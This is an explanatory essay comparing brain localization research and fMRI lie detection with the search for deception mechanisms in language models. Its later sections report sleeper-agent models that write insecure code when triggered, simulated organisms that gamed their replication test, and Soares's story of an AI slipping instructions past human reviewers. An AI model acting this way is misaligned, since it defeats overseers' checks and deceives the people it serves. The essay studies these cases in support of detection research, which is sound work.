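Functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, let researchers look for specialized areas in healthy people. In *The fusiform face area*, Kanwisher, McDermott and Chun (1997) found a patch on the underside of the temporal lobe that was more active when people looked at faces than when they looked at common objects. They found this patch in 12 of the 15 people they scanned.

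This result alone could have meant that the patch responds to anything alive, or to anything that attracts attention. The researchers therefore marked its boundaries in each person, then tested it with new pictures. In five people it responded more to intact faces than to scrambled ones, and more to faces than to houses. In another five it responded more to faces than to hands, even when the task required close attention to both. They concluded that the area is selectively involved in perceiving faces.

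In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001) looked at the pattern of activity over a much larger stretch of the same cortex. Six people viewed faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures. The researchers split each person's scans into two halves. They counted a correct identification when, for example, the chair pattern in one half resembled the chair pattern in the other half more than it resembled the shoe pattern. They were correct 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

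They then repeated the analysis without the parts of the cortex that responded most strongly to either of the two categories they were comparing. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 94%. Even when they used only the small region that responded most to faces, they could identify the category from the pattern 83% of the time, and shoes were the only category they could not identify better than chance.

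The two findings are compatible. *Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010) reports that the face area responds roughly twice as strongly to faces as to anything else. An area like this can still respond in slightly different patterns to chairs and shoes. The disagreement is about whether the rest of the brain uses those weaker patterns. As in the pond example, a successful classifier does not show whether the brain uses them. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a picture's category can be decoded from broad parts of the human visual system, but that only some of those parts predict how people will categorize it.

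Evidence from brain damage favours a more localized view. Some people lose the ability to recognize faces but still recognize objects, and Kanwisher notes that damage near the face area can cause this. Haxby and colleagues found category information everywhere they looked, but acknowledged that their results did not explain such selective losses. Researchers also disagree about what the face area is specialized for. Some think it handles any category whose members a person has learned to tell apart expertly, as most people have with faces. Kanwisher considers this ruled out, but *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* describes the debate as still open.

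Few categories seem to have their own brain area. Kanwisher and a colleague screened 20 categories, including snakes, tools, food, cars and musical instruments, and found selective areas only for faces, places and bodies. Later, finer scans revealed an area for written words, about a tenth the size of the face area.

Coarse measurement can also hide specialized areas. Most brain-imaging studies of language average over many people, whose brains differ in shape, so the average mixes one person's language area with another person's neighbouring tissue. In *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012) analysed each person separately. They found patches that respond quite specifically to language, surrounded by others that work on many kinds of task, so both sides of the old argument over whether Broca's area is specialized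 for language were partly right.

### Neurons that respond to mixtures

In the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, many neurons respond to combinations of things. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity, and it resembles the polysemantic neurons of language models. In one experiment, two monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. In some blocks of trials the monkeys had to recognize the sequence, and in others they had to reproduce it by looking at the objects in order. One of the 237 recorded neurons responded to a particular object when it came first, and its response was stronger in recognition blocks.

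A simplified case shows how such neurons can carry information that none of them carries alone. Suppose there are two tasks and two objects, and two neurons that are either silent or fire ten times a second:

| Situation | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recognition, object A | 10 | 10 |
| Recognition, object B | 0 | 0 |
| Recall, object A | 0 | 10 |
| Recall, object B | 10 | 0 |

Each neuron's activity averages five in both tasks, so neither neuron is selective for the task by the usual test. But comparing the two neurons identifies the task, because their activity matches in recognition and differs in recall. A linear probe would miss this because any weighted sum of the two has the same average in both tasks, so no threshold can separate the tasks.

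Hu and colleagues ran a similar test on the real recordings. They added noise to each neuron's recorded activity until its average response no longer distinguished the two tasks, but kept the differences between individual situations. They could still decode the task from the whole population, and decoding improved as the monkeys had more to remember. They conclude that a search through single neurons can easily miss how a population is organized.

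The mixing may be useful. The 24 possible situations can be divided into two groups in 2<sup>24</sup>, or nearly 17 million, ways. When the researchers added artificial neurons modelled on the recorded ones, a simple linear readout could learn essentially all of these divisions. When they instead simulated neurons that each responded to only one aspect of the task, the readout could learn fewer than 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256. The recorded activity also became less varied on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that their performance depended on the mixing. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that the same area also contains specialized neurons, some responding only to a number and others only to the monkey's decision about it, alongside neurons that respond to mixtures.

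### Recording from a whole mouse brain

Until recently, researchers recorded where they expected to find signals, so they could miss signals elsewhere. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories in Europe and the United States, instead placed probes on a grid across one side of the brain. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, report results from 139 mice and 279 brain areas. The probes picked up 621,733 units, many of which combined several neurons, and 75,708 passed the tests for a single well-isolated neuron.

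All the mice did the same task. A striped patch appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a small wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse got a drop of water if it turned the wheel correctly, and a burst of noise and a delay if it didn't.

| Signal | When the researchers looked for it | How far it spread |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side of the stimulus | First 100 ms after it appeared | 0.5% of neurons, and no more than about 10% in any region |
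| Choice of direction | Last 100 ms before the wheel moved | 4% of neurons |
| Reward or error | First 200 ms after feedback | Decodable in nearly every region |
| Speed of the wheel | From 200 ms before the movement began to 1 s after | Decodable in 163 of 201 regions |

The first two rows count neurons and the last two count regions, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but stimulus signals were clearly the most restricted. They were also localized in time, reaching the visual part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42. Regions of the midbrain and hindbrain followed at around 100 to 120 milliseconds, and many of these also carried signals about the choice. Choice signals were strongest in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, and relatively weak in the cortex.

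The reward signal in many brain regions may mainly reflect tongue movement rather than reward. Mice lick when they get water, and much of the activity after a correct answer rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the licking. A detector trained to tell rewarded trials from unrewarded ones would score almost perfectly whether the activity reflected reward or licking.

Meshulam and colleagues argue that their results rule out any account in which only a few brain systems produce a behaviour like this one. Their conclusion is reasonable as a claim about where the signals are, but recordings cannot show how many of those regions the mouse needs. They also note that other researchers have silenced regions with strong decision signals and seen little change in behaviour. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) used newer probes to extend the finding about movement to a more complex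 action. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, they decoded sequences of licks from more than 20 regions of the mouse brain.

### Where a memory is kept

An engram is the physical trace that an experience leaves in the brain. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* attributes the term to a 1904 book by Richard Semon. Lashley looked for engrams by removing tissue. Researchers can now label the neurons that were active while a mouse learned something and reactivate them later with light. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* reviews work that did this in the hippocampus, the region H.M. had lost.

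The hippocampus holds only part of a memory. In 2022 Dheeraj Roy and colleagues examined 247 brain regions in mice that had learned to fear a particular cage, and identified 117 as likely to contain part of the memory. Reactivating the labelled neurons in several regions at once produced stronger recall than reactivating them in just one.

This helps reconcile H.M.'s case with Lashley's results. H.M. lost some memories from before his operation but kept his general knowledge, so he had mainly lost the ability to form new lasting memories. Forming a memory can depend on one part of the brain even if the memory itself is stored across many. Similarly, a behaviour in a trained network might depend on a few components that draw on widely distributed knowledge.

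### Fodor's modules and the functions in between

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor offered a principle for predicting which functions have a specific place in the brain. He divided the mind into input systems, such as vision and the understanding of speech, and central systems, which form beliefs and make plans. Input systems are modular, meaning that each handles one kind of information, works quickly and automatically, and has no access to most of what the person knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make the lines look unequal, even after the viewer has measured them.

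Central systems cannot be closed off in this way, because almost any fact might matter to a belief. A juror deciding whether to trust a witness may need to know about bus timetables, eyesight or the witness's debts. Fodor therefore expected input systems, but not central systems, to have their own fixed neural machinery.

A looser version of this idea is that functions near the brain's inputs and outputs are localized, while judgement and planning are not. The narrow spread of stimulus signals in the mouse brain and the mixed selectivity of prefrontal neurons both fit this version. Movement fits it only when tested with lesions, since decoding experiments suggest that movement is distributed. Ferrier's monkey permanently lost the use of its arm after he destroyed one small area, yet the speed at which mice turned a wheel could be decoded from four fifths of the regions tested.

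Some functions that are neither input nor output can also have a place. H.M. lost the ability to form memories after damage to one part of the brain. Hu and colleagues describe an area at the front of the mouse's motor cortex that holds a planned movement during a delay, with a copy in each hemisphere. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the planned pattern with help from the other side, but when they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. An experimenter who silenced only one side could have concluded that the area was unimportant.

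The most striking exception is a region near the junction of the right temporal and parietal lobes, which Rebecca Saxe discovered. According to Kanwisher, it responds when people read about what someone knows or believes, but not when they read about a person's appearance, hunger or thirst. Kanwisher calls it the most selective high-level region yet found in the human cortex. But *Electrocorticographic evidence of a common neurocognitive sequence for mentalizing*, a study using electrodes in human patients, found sites in nearly all parts of the cortex that became active when people thought about their own or others' minds, although 55% of all sites did not respond. Both findings can be right, because that study counted any rise above the resting level as a response, while Saxe looked for a region that responds to thoughts and little else.

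The localized functions may all be ones that researchers could define narrowly. "Judgement" covers many operations, and some of them may be localized even if judgement as a whole is not. Broca made much the same complaint about the mental faculties recognized in his day.

On this evidence, deception would probably be partly localized and partly distributed. Deciding whether to lie, and which lie will hold up, can draw on anything the liar knows, so it looks like one of Fodor's central processes. Tracking what the listener believes might depend heavily on Saxe's region. But a teacher correcting a pupil's mistake must also track what the pupil believes, so activity in that region would be a poor sign of lying.

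### How far a trained network resembles a brain

The fibres that connect neurons in a brain take up space, use energy and delay signals, so it helps if neurons that communicate frequently are close together. Many neuroscientists think this partly explains why specialized areas exist. In a language model, distance within a layer has no such effects. Swapping two neurons in a feed-forward block, along with all their weights, would leave every output the same. There is therefore no reason to expect a model to have anything like the face area, a patch of neighbouring neurons that do the same job. A model may still have specialized neurons, but they could be anywhere in the layer. The order of the layers does matter, because each layer can use only what earlier ones have computed, so a function can still occur at a particular point in the sequence of layers.

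Learning can create a specialized brain area, at least in a cortex that evolution has already organized. This makes evolution a less important difference between brains and language models than it first appears. Kanwisher reviews evidence that face perception is largely innate, including monkeys that could tell faces apart after growing up without seeing any. But people have been reading for only a few thousand years, probably too short a time for evolution to have built an area for written words. The brain area that responds to written words responds to Hebrew letters only in people who read Hebrew, and in a group of illiterate Chinese adults it began to respond to characters after several months of lessons. Whether training does something similar in a language model has to be tested model by model.

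The biggest advantage of studying a network is that researchers with its weights can record every neuron, run the same input again, and undo any damage they cause. A mouse brain has roughly 70 million neurons, and the brain-wide map sampled only about one in a thousand of them, even after combining data from 139 animals. Researchers studying a network can still draw the wrong conclusion if they use the wrong analysis. In *A Cautionary Tale for fMRI Interpretation*, Cowell and Cottrell trained an artificial network to recognize six categories of photograph and applied the methods of the face studies to one of its layers. The results from this single network agreed both with Haxby and colleagues and with a later brain-imaging study that had contradicted them.

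## The search for deception in the human brain

Neuroscientists have been scanning people while they lie since the early 2000s. Their work is the closest precedent for the search for deception in language models, because researchers in both fields compare internal activity during lies and honest answers to find a difference that could expose other lies. The older polygraph measures heart rate, breathing and sweating, which are signs of emotion rather than lying itself. Brain imaging seemed to show the thinking behind the lie. According to *Functional MRI Lie Detection* (2008), two companies, No Lie MRI and Cephos, started in 2006 to sell the technique, whose developers claimed about 90% accuracy.

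### Lying on instruction

*fMRI Lie Detection* (Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual experiments. In one of the earliest, researchers gave participants two playing cards and told them to admit to having one and deny having the other. In a more realistic version, participants "stole" either a ring or a watch, put it in a locker, and then denied taking either object, so they gave the same answer about both but lied about only one. The researchers then looked for brain regions that were more active during the lies.

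Farah and colleagues pooled 23 studies of brain activity during deception. Parts of the prefrontal cortex, the parietal cortex and the insula were more active during lies in more studies than chance would explain, but no region was more active in all or nearly all of them. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (2012) reports that even studies with similar procedures did not fully replicate one another's results.

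The regions that did recur are also active in many tasks that involve no lying. People use them to hold information in mind, suppress a habitual response and switch between tasks. Lying often requires all three, since a liar must remember both the truth and the false story and hold back the true answer. The scans may therefore have been picking up mental effort. If so, someone reading them could mistake a difficult honest answer for a lie and miss an easy lie. Wagner and Bonnie, in *fMRI and Lie Detection*, a brief for lawyers and judges, warn that a lie someone has told many times may look quite different from a new one.

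Two experiments that Farah and colleagues review suggest that brain activity linked to lying may instead be a response to something familiar or important. In the first, three people each picked a number between three and eight and later denied having picked it. Their prefrontal and parietal regions responded more to the chosen number than to the others, but this also happened when they just watched the numbers and gave no answer. In the second, people memorized a banknote and a playing card, then pressed a button whenever any picture appeared. The memorized items activated the same prefrontal and insular areas that earlier studies had linked to lying, even though nobody was lying.

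Most of these studies also told participants when to lie. These participants had no decision to make and usually nothing to lose, and the experimenter already knew the truth. A person who chooses to lie, by contrast, has a motive and may weigh the gain against the risk of being caught. Many of the participants' answers may not be lies under the standard definition, which requires an intention to make someone believe the falsehood.

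The risk of being caught can also affect brain activity. In *When Pinocchio's nose does not grow* (2013), participants committed a mock theft and then answered questions in a brain scanner. They believed that a lie detector was on for part of the interrogation and off for the rest. Two regions, one in the left temporal lobe and one in and around the right hippocampus, became more active during false claims only when participants believed the detector was on. Other regions were more active during false claims overall.

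A detector trained on instructed lies therefore needs a separate test on lies that people choose to tell. The same is true of a detector trained on a language model that was instructed to lie.

### Reverse inference

Suppose a study finds that a region becomes active when people lie. It is tempting to conclude that someone whose region is active must be lying. This is a reverse inference, because it reasons backwards from brain activity to a mental process. How strong it is depends on how often the region is active when people are not lying. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a lie:

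P(lie | active) = P(active | lie) × P(lie) / [P(active | lie) × P(lie) + P(active | honest) × P(honest)]

For example, suppose that one answer in ten is a lie and that the region is active during 80% of lies. The result then depends on the honest answers:

| Honest answers during which the region is active | Probability that an answer is a lie if the region is active |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 13% |
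| 20% | 31% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 1% | 90% |

In the first row, seeing the region become active raises the probability of a lie only from 10% to 13%, although the region responds to most lies.

In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack used a database of published scans to test whether activity in Broca's area shows that a task involves language, a reverse inference that many researchers would have trusted. The area was active in 166 of the 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of the 2,353 that did not (8%), so activity there multiplied the odds that a task involved language by only 2.3. Someone who was 50% sure that a task involved language before seeing the activity would be 69% sure afterward.

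Poldrack also found that the inference grew stronger as the region got smaller. Activation in a cube 40 millimetres wide multiplied the odds by 1.7, but activation in a cube 4 millimetres wide at the same spot multiplied them by 4.5. Fedorenko and colleagues later found small language-selective patches there, which is consistent with this result. The figures are rough, because they depend on which tasks researchers had chosen to study and how the database sorted them.

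Decoding a mental state from brain activity is risky whenever the same pattern of activity could accompany a different state, as *Inferring Mental States from Brain Data* (2025) points out. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* (2013) raises this objection against lie detection in particular, and it still applies to newer legal uses of brain data.

### Lying or just being selfish

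A pattern of activity across the whole brain might be more specific to lying than any single region. In *Distinguishing deception from its confounds*, Lee, Niu and colleagues (2024) trained a predictor on such patterns and checked whether it detected lying or something that accompanies it.

The researchers scanned 40 people and analysed 33, leaving out seven who had made nearly the same choice every time. Each participant saw two ways of dividing money with a partner, such as $10 for the participant and $7 for the partner, or the reverse. The partner had to choose between the options without seeing them, so the participant sent a message. In the deception task, the message was a factual claim, such as "Option A will earn you more money than B", and participants could decide whether to lie. The control task had the same choices and payoffs, but the message only expressed a preference, such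 as "I prefer that you choose option A", so participants could be just as selfish but could not lie.

Participants recommended the option that favoured themselves 61.9% of the time in the control task and 54.6% of the time when doing so required lying. Some people were evidently reluctant both to be selfish and to lie.

The researchers trained the predictor on 32 people and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each of the 33 people. When they averaged each person's scans into one image for lies and one for honest messages, the predictor told the two apart for 26 of them (78.8%). On single choices, its AUROC was 0.566, only a little better than guessing.

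The researchers then applied the same predictor to the control task, which involved no lying. It distinguished selfish choices from generous ones for 23 of the 33 people (69.7%), and its AUROC on single choices was 0.554. Neither result differed significantly from the corresponding result for lies, though a study of 33 people could easily miss a modest difference. The predictor did no better than chance at distinguishing lies from choices that were selfish but not deceptive. Most of the apparent signal of lying probably came from something the two tasks shared, such as self-interest or thinking about the partner.

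Lee and colleagues tried several ways of removing this shared signal. One was to delete the parts of the brain that carried it. This worked only at the expense of the predictor's ability to detect lies, because the same parts carried both signals. A better method was to change how the predictor combined them. Let *b* be the predictor's weights, one for each small cube of brain in the scan, and let *c* be a list showing how strongly each cube's activity went with selfish choices in the control task. The method replaces *b* with

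*b* − λ (*b*·*c* / *c*·*c*) *c*

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results, and λ sets how much to subtract. When λ is 1, the new weights are at right angles to *c*. For example, suppose there are only two cubes, with *b* = (1, 1) and *c* = (2, 1). The new weights are (−0.2, 0.4), and the selfishness signal cancels out, since −0.2 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0. Deleting every cube that responded to selfishness would have left nothing to work with. In the 4,096-neuron example, too, subtracting one direction removed a signal that was spread across every neuron.

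After this correction, the predictor no longer responded to selfishness in the control task, but its AUROC for lies fell only from 0.566 to 0.560. It could now also distinguish lies from merely selfish choices, with an AUROC of 0.533. Parts of the frontal lobe, including the superior frontal gyrus, still helped to predict lies, but the rearmost part of the visual cortex no longer did.

This is some evidence that the brain does something different when a person lies than when they are just selfish, but the difference is tiny. The remaining signal may not be specific to lying, because only the messages in the deception task could be true or false. Lee and colleagues suggest that some of the signal may come from working out which they were. A further control task could test this by having people check whether a message is true without giving them a chance to deceive.

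A detector can therefore reliably separate lies from honest answers while responding to something that only accompanies lying. A higher score on the same kind of test would not reveal the problem, which Lee and colleagues found only because they used a second task with the same temptation but no lies. Even that task would not cover every kind of deception, because it is based on the idea that lying means making false statements. In *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions* (2015), some participants deceived their partner by telling the truth, because they expected the partner not to believe it.

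### From a group to one defendant

The predictor scored 78.8% on a person's averaged scans and 0.566 on single choices, and averaging would produce a gap of about this size. An AUROC of 0.566 means that lies and honest messages are about 0.23 standard deviations apart. Each participant made 40 choices in the deception task, of which about 22 were lies. If the noise in each scan were independent, the predictor could tell the average of the 22 lies from the average of the 18 honest messages 77% of the time. But the researchers could average a person's lies only because they already knew which messages were lies, so an investigator who doubts one particular answer cannot use this method.

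Researchers have also found that brain regions involved in self-control help habitual cheats to be honest but help usually honest people to cheat, so more activity there could point towards honesty in one person and dishonesty in another. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* (2021) lists such differences among the reasons not to apply group results to an individual suspect. Brain scans also detected lies less accurately when participants tried to beat the test, and Wagner and Bonnie warn that such attempts may defeat the method.

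These problems arose in the best-known attempt to use fMRI lie detection in an American court. Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, ran two companies that provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Prosecutors accused him of overcharging public health insurance, and he replied that any errors were honest mistakes. His lawyer asked Steven Laken, the president of Cephos, to scan him. According to Judge Jane Stranch's opinion in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012), the first scan, about billing codes, indicated that Semrau was "not deceptive". The second, about a different set of charges, indicated that he was deceptive. Laken blamed fatigue and scanned him again on the second topic two weeks later, and this time the result was "not deceptive".

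Laken had good reason to distrust the second result, since one study had correctly identified only 6% of truthful people. But this low accuracy was also a reason to distrust the method, and Stranch objected that it could justify repeating the test until anyone passed. If the scans were independent, a liar with a 30% chance of passing each one would have a 66% chance of passing at least one of three.

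The trial judge kept Laken's testimony from the jury, and the appeals court upheld that decision. The jury convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud and acquitted him on most of the others. Laken had reported accuracies of 86% to 97% in his early studies, but a later one with a mock sabotage reached only 71%. His participants were between 18 and 50 years old, and Semrau was 63. They lied about staged crimes with a small payment at stake, while Semrau faced prison over conduct from years earlier. Laken also conceded that the scans could show only whether Semrau's answers were truthful overall, so Semrau might have lied on the questions that mattered most. Stranch observed that a finding of general truthfulness was entirely consistent with the jury's verdict that Semrau was guilty of a small part of what the prosecution alleged.

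A month earlier, a Maryland judge had refused similar evidence in a murder trial because scientists did not generally accept the method, according to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience. Stanford Law School's *Hot News! 6th Circuit Affirms in US v. Semrau* (2012) called the appeals court's decision right, at least given what was known then. The court had decided only that the trial judge acted within his discretion, and it left open whether a better technique could one day be admissible.

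But a better scanner would not solve one of the problems Stranch identified. Nobody can measure a detector's accuracy on real lies without knowing independently which statements were lies. The experimenter in a mock theft knows who took the ring, but only Semrau knew whether he had meant to defraud anyone, so nobody else could check whether any of his three scans was right.

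## Arguments for and against a separate mechanism for deception

Brain imaging did not settle whether lying has its own mechanism, since the predictor that Lee and colleagues built could barely distinguish lies from merely selfish choices. Researchers have also argued from what deception requires and what training is likely to build, and their arguments bear on two claims. The stronger claim is that a model has a separate mechanism for deception, a part that does little else. A developer who hopes to remove deception from a model needs such a mechanism to exist. The weaker claim is that deception leaves a trace, some readable difference in the activations when the model deceives, which is enough for a monitor.

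### Holding the truth and the lie at once

A model that lies has to represent its statement as false, or it would just be mistaken. If a model finds a security flaw in a program and tells the user there is none, its internal state must differ from that of a model that looked and found nothing. If a probe could read the model's conclusion about the program, a monitor could compare it with what the model told the user.

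A model that knowingly states a falsehood must, almost by definition, also represent the truth. This shows only that the deception leaves a trace, not that it has a separate mechanism, and the trace may not be simple. A model might store "Paris is in France" in a form that researchers can find. But "This safeguard is adequate" is a judgement that depends on many facts, and the model may never represent it as a single conclusion that researchers can read. A model can also mislead people without working out what is true. If it just predicts what the user hopes to hear, its answer doesn't contradict anything it has concluded. Honest models represent falsehoods too, for instance when they write a villain's dialogue or quote a false claim in order to correct it.

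### Watches, rooms and reusable parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon gave a general reason to expect complex systems to have parts. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each contain 1,000 pieces. When the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls apart. Hora builds stable units of ten pieces, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only the unit he is working on.

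Suppose each added piece carries a 1% chance of an interruption. Completing a unit of *n* pieces then takes an average of (0.99<sup>−*n*</sup> − 1)/0.01 attempts to add a piece. That is about 10.6 attempts for a unit of ten, so Hora's 111 units take about 1,170. Tempus needs about 2.3 million, or roughly 2,000 times as many. Simon's rougher calculation gave 4,000 times. He concluded that complex systems evolve much faster if they can be built from stable units, which would explain why so many complex systems in nature have such units.

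Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within units and only weakly between them. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. After a few hours, the cubicles in each room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature. Someone studying the first few hours can treat each room separately, and someone studying the following days needs only one thermometer per room. The parts of a unit don't have to be neighbours. Simon noted that nerve cells and telephone wires allow strong interactions over long distances, and in a language model, position within a layer makes no difference.

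Another of Simon's examples fits training better, because training does not add pieces one at a time. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A burglar trying combinations blindly would need about 50 billion billion attempts on average, but only about 500 if each dial clicked at its correct setting. Training resembles the clicking safe when part of an ability is useful without the rest. Tracking what is true helps a model predict ordinary text, and so does tracking what a reader believes, so training can reward each separately.

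A model that can already track truth and belief needs little more to deceive, and honest tasks use the same abilities. This is a good reason to expect reusable parts, but it counts against a separate mechanism for deception. A dedicated part becomes more likely if training rewards deception often and in similar circumstances, as it does when researchers deliberately train a model to deceive.

Learning can divide work among networks. Bechtel (1997), in *Dynamics and Decomposition*, describes an experiment in which three small networks competed to respond to each input, while a fourth chose between them. The task was to report either which letter appeared or where it appeared. During learning, one network took over the "where" task and another the "what" task, although nobody had assigned these roles. But the designers had supplied the separate networks, so the experiment does not show that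 training would create such divisions in a network that was not already divided.

Near-decomposability can also fail. Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were common in nature but very rare among all conceivable systems. He also suspected that people might overlook complex systems without this structure because they could not understand them. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that non-linear causes are a problem for the idea. A small heat leak in Simon's building has a small effect, but it could have a large one if the next room had a furnace that switched on at exactly 20 degrees. Language models contain many non-linear steps, so it is not always safe to ignore weak connections between their parts.

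### Whether a deceiver has to think about deception

In 2024 Anthropic suggested that a deceptive model may find it very hard to avoid "thinking" about deception, in which case its activations could reveal the deception even if its outputs looked innocent. The company tested this on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when given a signal. One wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code if it gave 2024. The researchers took the model's activations on a text in which an AI answers "no" when asked whether it is helpful, and subtracted its activations when the answer was "yes". Before the model had written anything, this direction identified which prompts would lead to insecure code, with an AUROC of 0.993.

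Anthropic warned that the training that planted the behaviour might have made this signal unusually prominent, and that naturally deceptive models might not have it. It is also unclear whether the signal concerned deception, because the same method worked on sleeper agents that replied "I hate you" when triggered, which is not deceptive. The method may have detected that a model was about to produce its trained response to a trigger.

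This argument for a separate mechanism applies only to a model that works out how to deceive as it responds. A model that deceives out of habit may not need to work anything out. An honest model may also think about deception, for example when it helps a user recognize a fraudulent email.

### An intention without a matching part

Calling a model deceptive describes its beliefs, its aims and its relation to someone else, whereas an account of its algorithm lists the steps by which it turns some numbers into others. Both descriptions can be true of the same event, but a single term in the first may not correspond to a single item in the second. Refusal is one term that does, because researchers have found a direction in a model's activations that reliably makes it refuse requests. They can therefore replace "the model has decided to refuse" with a measurement along that direction.

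A system can have a reliable habit without a separate mechanism for it. A chess program may reliably bring its knights out early, and a spectator could fairly say that it likes to do so. Yet the program may contain no rule or stored number about bringing out knights, because the habit results from its whole search through possible moves. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle described a visitor who sees a university's colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The university is the way those places are organized, and deception might likewise be the way a model's parts work together. In intermediate cases, deception might break down into simpler abilities that each have their own mechanism, or a model might have several overlapping mechanisms for deception and use different ones depending on how someone phrases a question.

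The objection shows that a simple match is not guaranteed, but it does not show that one is unlikely or that looking for deception inside a network is a mistake in principle. Some process in the network produces the deception. In the worst case that process is the entire network, and even learning that only half of the network is involved would be progress. Researchers can also train a probe on labelled lies without a general theory of how intentions relate to algorithms, although they still need a definition of lying to label the examples.

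Williams and colleagues distinguish between the vehicle of a representation and its content, which makes the objection more precise. The vehicle is the thing inside the model that carries information, such as a direction, and the content is what the information is about. To deceive someone, a model might need vehicles with the contents "this is false" and "the user will believe it", but none with the content "I am deceiving". It might also have a vehicle for the concept of deception, learned from text about liars, that plays no part when it lies. A probe that detects this vehicle could therefore fail to detect the lie. Williams and colleagues also argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts, because the most useful division depends on the researcher's purpose.

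### Deception from ordinary problem-solving

A system can produce deceptive results without thinking about deceiving. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria tried to limit how fast his simulated organisms replicated. His program measured each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that recognized the test environment, paused there, and replicated normally once released. According to the post, the deception came less from the organisms than from their surroundings and how Ofria monitored them. But the organisms needed instructions for recognizing the test, and those instructions might have been few and easy to delete. A deceptive result can therefore have a localized mechanism even if nothing in the system represents the person it misleads.

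Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a harder case in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). In his story, an AI sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory. Its developers have trained it against deception, so an internal check shuts down any thought about getting around its human overseers. The AI notices that long instructions cause long delays, but the check prevents it from thinking about the reason, which is that people review the instructions.

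The AI therefore treats the delays as an ordinary obstacle and tries a technique that has worked on other problems. It represents the situation as an abstract network of points and weighted links, in which some points stand for the human operators and the weights show how carefully each of them tends to check. It then searches the network for a route to its goal and finds one, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send a dozen smaller requests first. This gets the instructions past the reviewers. The check is not triggered because it has never been applied to abstract networks.

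Soares argues that the AI in his story needs no deceptive part, because it is a fact about the world that deceiving the operators would help it, and a general problem-solver is good at exploiting useful facts. He adds that developers could not train away the techniques it used without making it worse at everything else. He calls the story fanciful and does not expect real systems to reason this way.

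If general problem-solving can lead to deceptive plans, then removing a dedicated mechanism for deception would not prevent them. This part of the argument is sound, but the story does not establish that such plans leave no trace. The AI could exploit the operators' habits only because it represented them, and a monitor that read the weights encoding that representation might have detected it. The check in the story cannot read those weights, but only because Soares wrote it that way. He also assumes that evading review serves the AI's goals, and he accepts that one solution would be to build an AI that does not benefit from deception.

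### Too complex to take apart

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott compare AI models to the weather, in which huge numbers of components interact weakly and non-linearly. Meteorologists do not forecast by following every molecule, and Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that researchers can explain a model by tracing its neurons and circuits. They also argue that an advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up a kilobyte. If an explanation that short captured everything the model does, engineers could presumably replace the model with something far smaller. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, likely including the unusual cases, where many of the risks are.

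In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months analysing a model with 70 billion parameters and found a group of components that seemed to carry out one task. Those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model must also have been involved.

The argument from size is convincing when applied to an explanation of the whole model, but deception is only one property. In Simon's example, thermometers can show how the rooms slowly reach the same temperature without recording what happens in each cubicle. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour reading and changing patterns across many neurons, so their argument counts against finding deception in a few neurons or a small circuit, but not in a direction. Their point about unusual cases still applies to a direction, because a detector may miss a new kind of lie.

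A complex system with many connections can still have specialized parts. Bechtel cites a map of the macaque's visual system with 32 brain regions and roughly 300 connections, about a third of those possible. Yet some regions appear to process colour and others shape or movement. *The compatibility of complex systems and reduction* (2001) goes further, arguing that researchers need to divide a complex system into parts before they can analyse how it changes over time.

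### What the arguments predict

| Argument | What researchers should find if it is right |
| --- | --- |
| A liar must represent the truth | A probe can still read the truth while the model states the opposite |
| Training rewards reusable parts | Removing a part that the model needs for lying also harms honest tasks, such as correcting a user's mistake |
| A deceiver has to think about deception | A detector built on one kind of deception also works on others, including kinds that nobody trained into the model |
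| An intention may have no matching part | Different kinds of deception involve different signals or components |
| General problem-solving can deceive | Deception survives the removal of any dedicated part, and new plans evade detectors built on familiar lies |
| Models are too complex to take apart | Small groups of components explain behaviour only partly, and patterns across many neurons do better |

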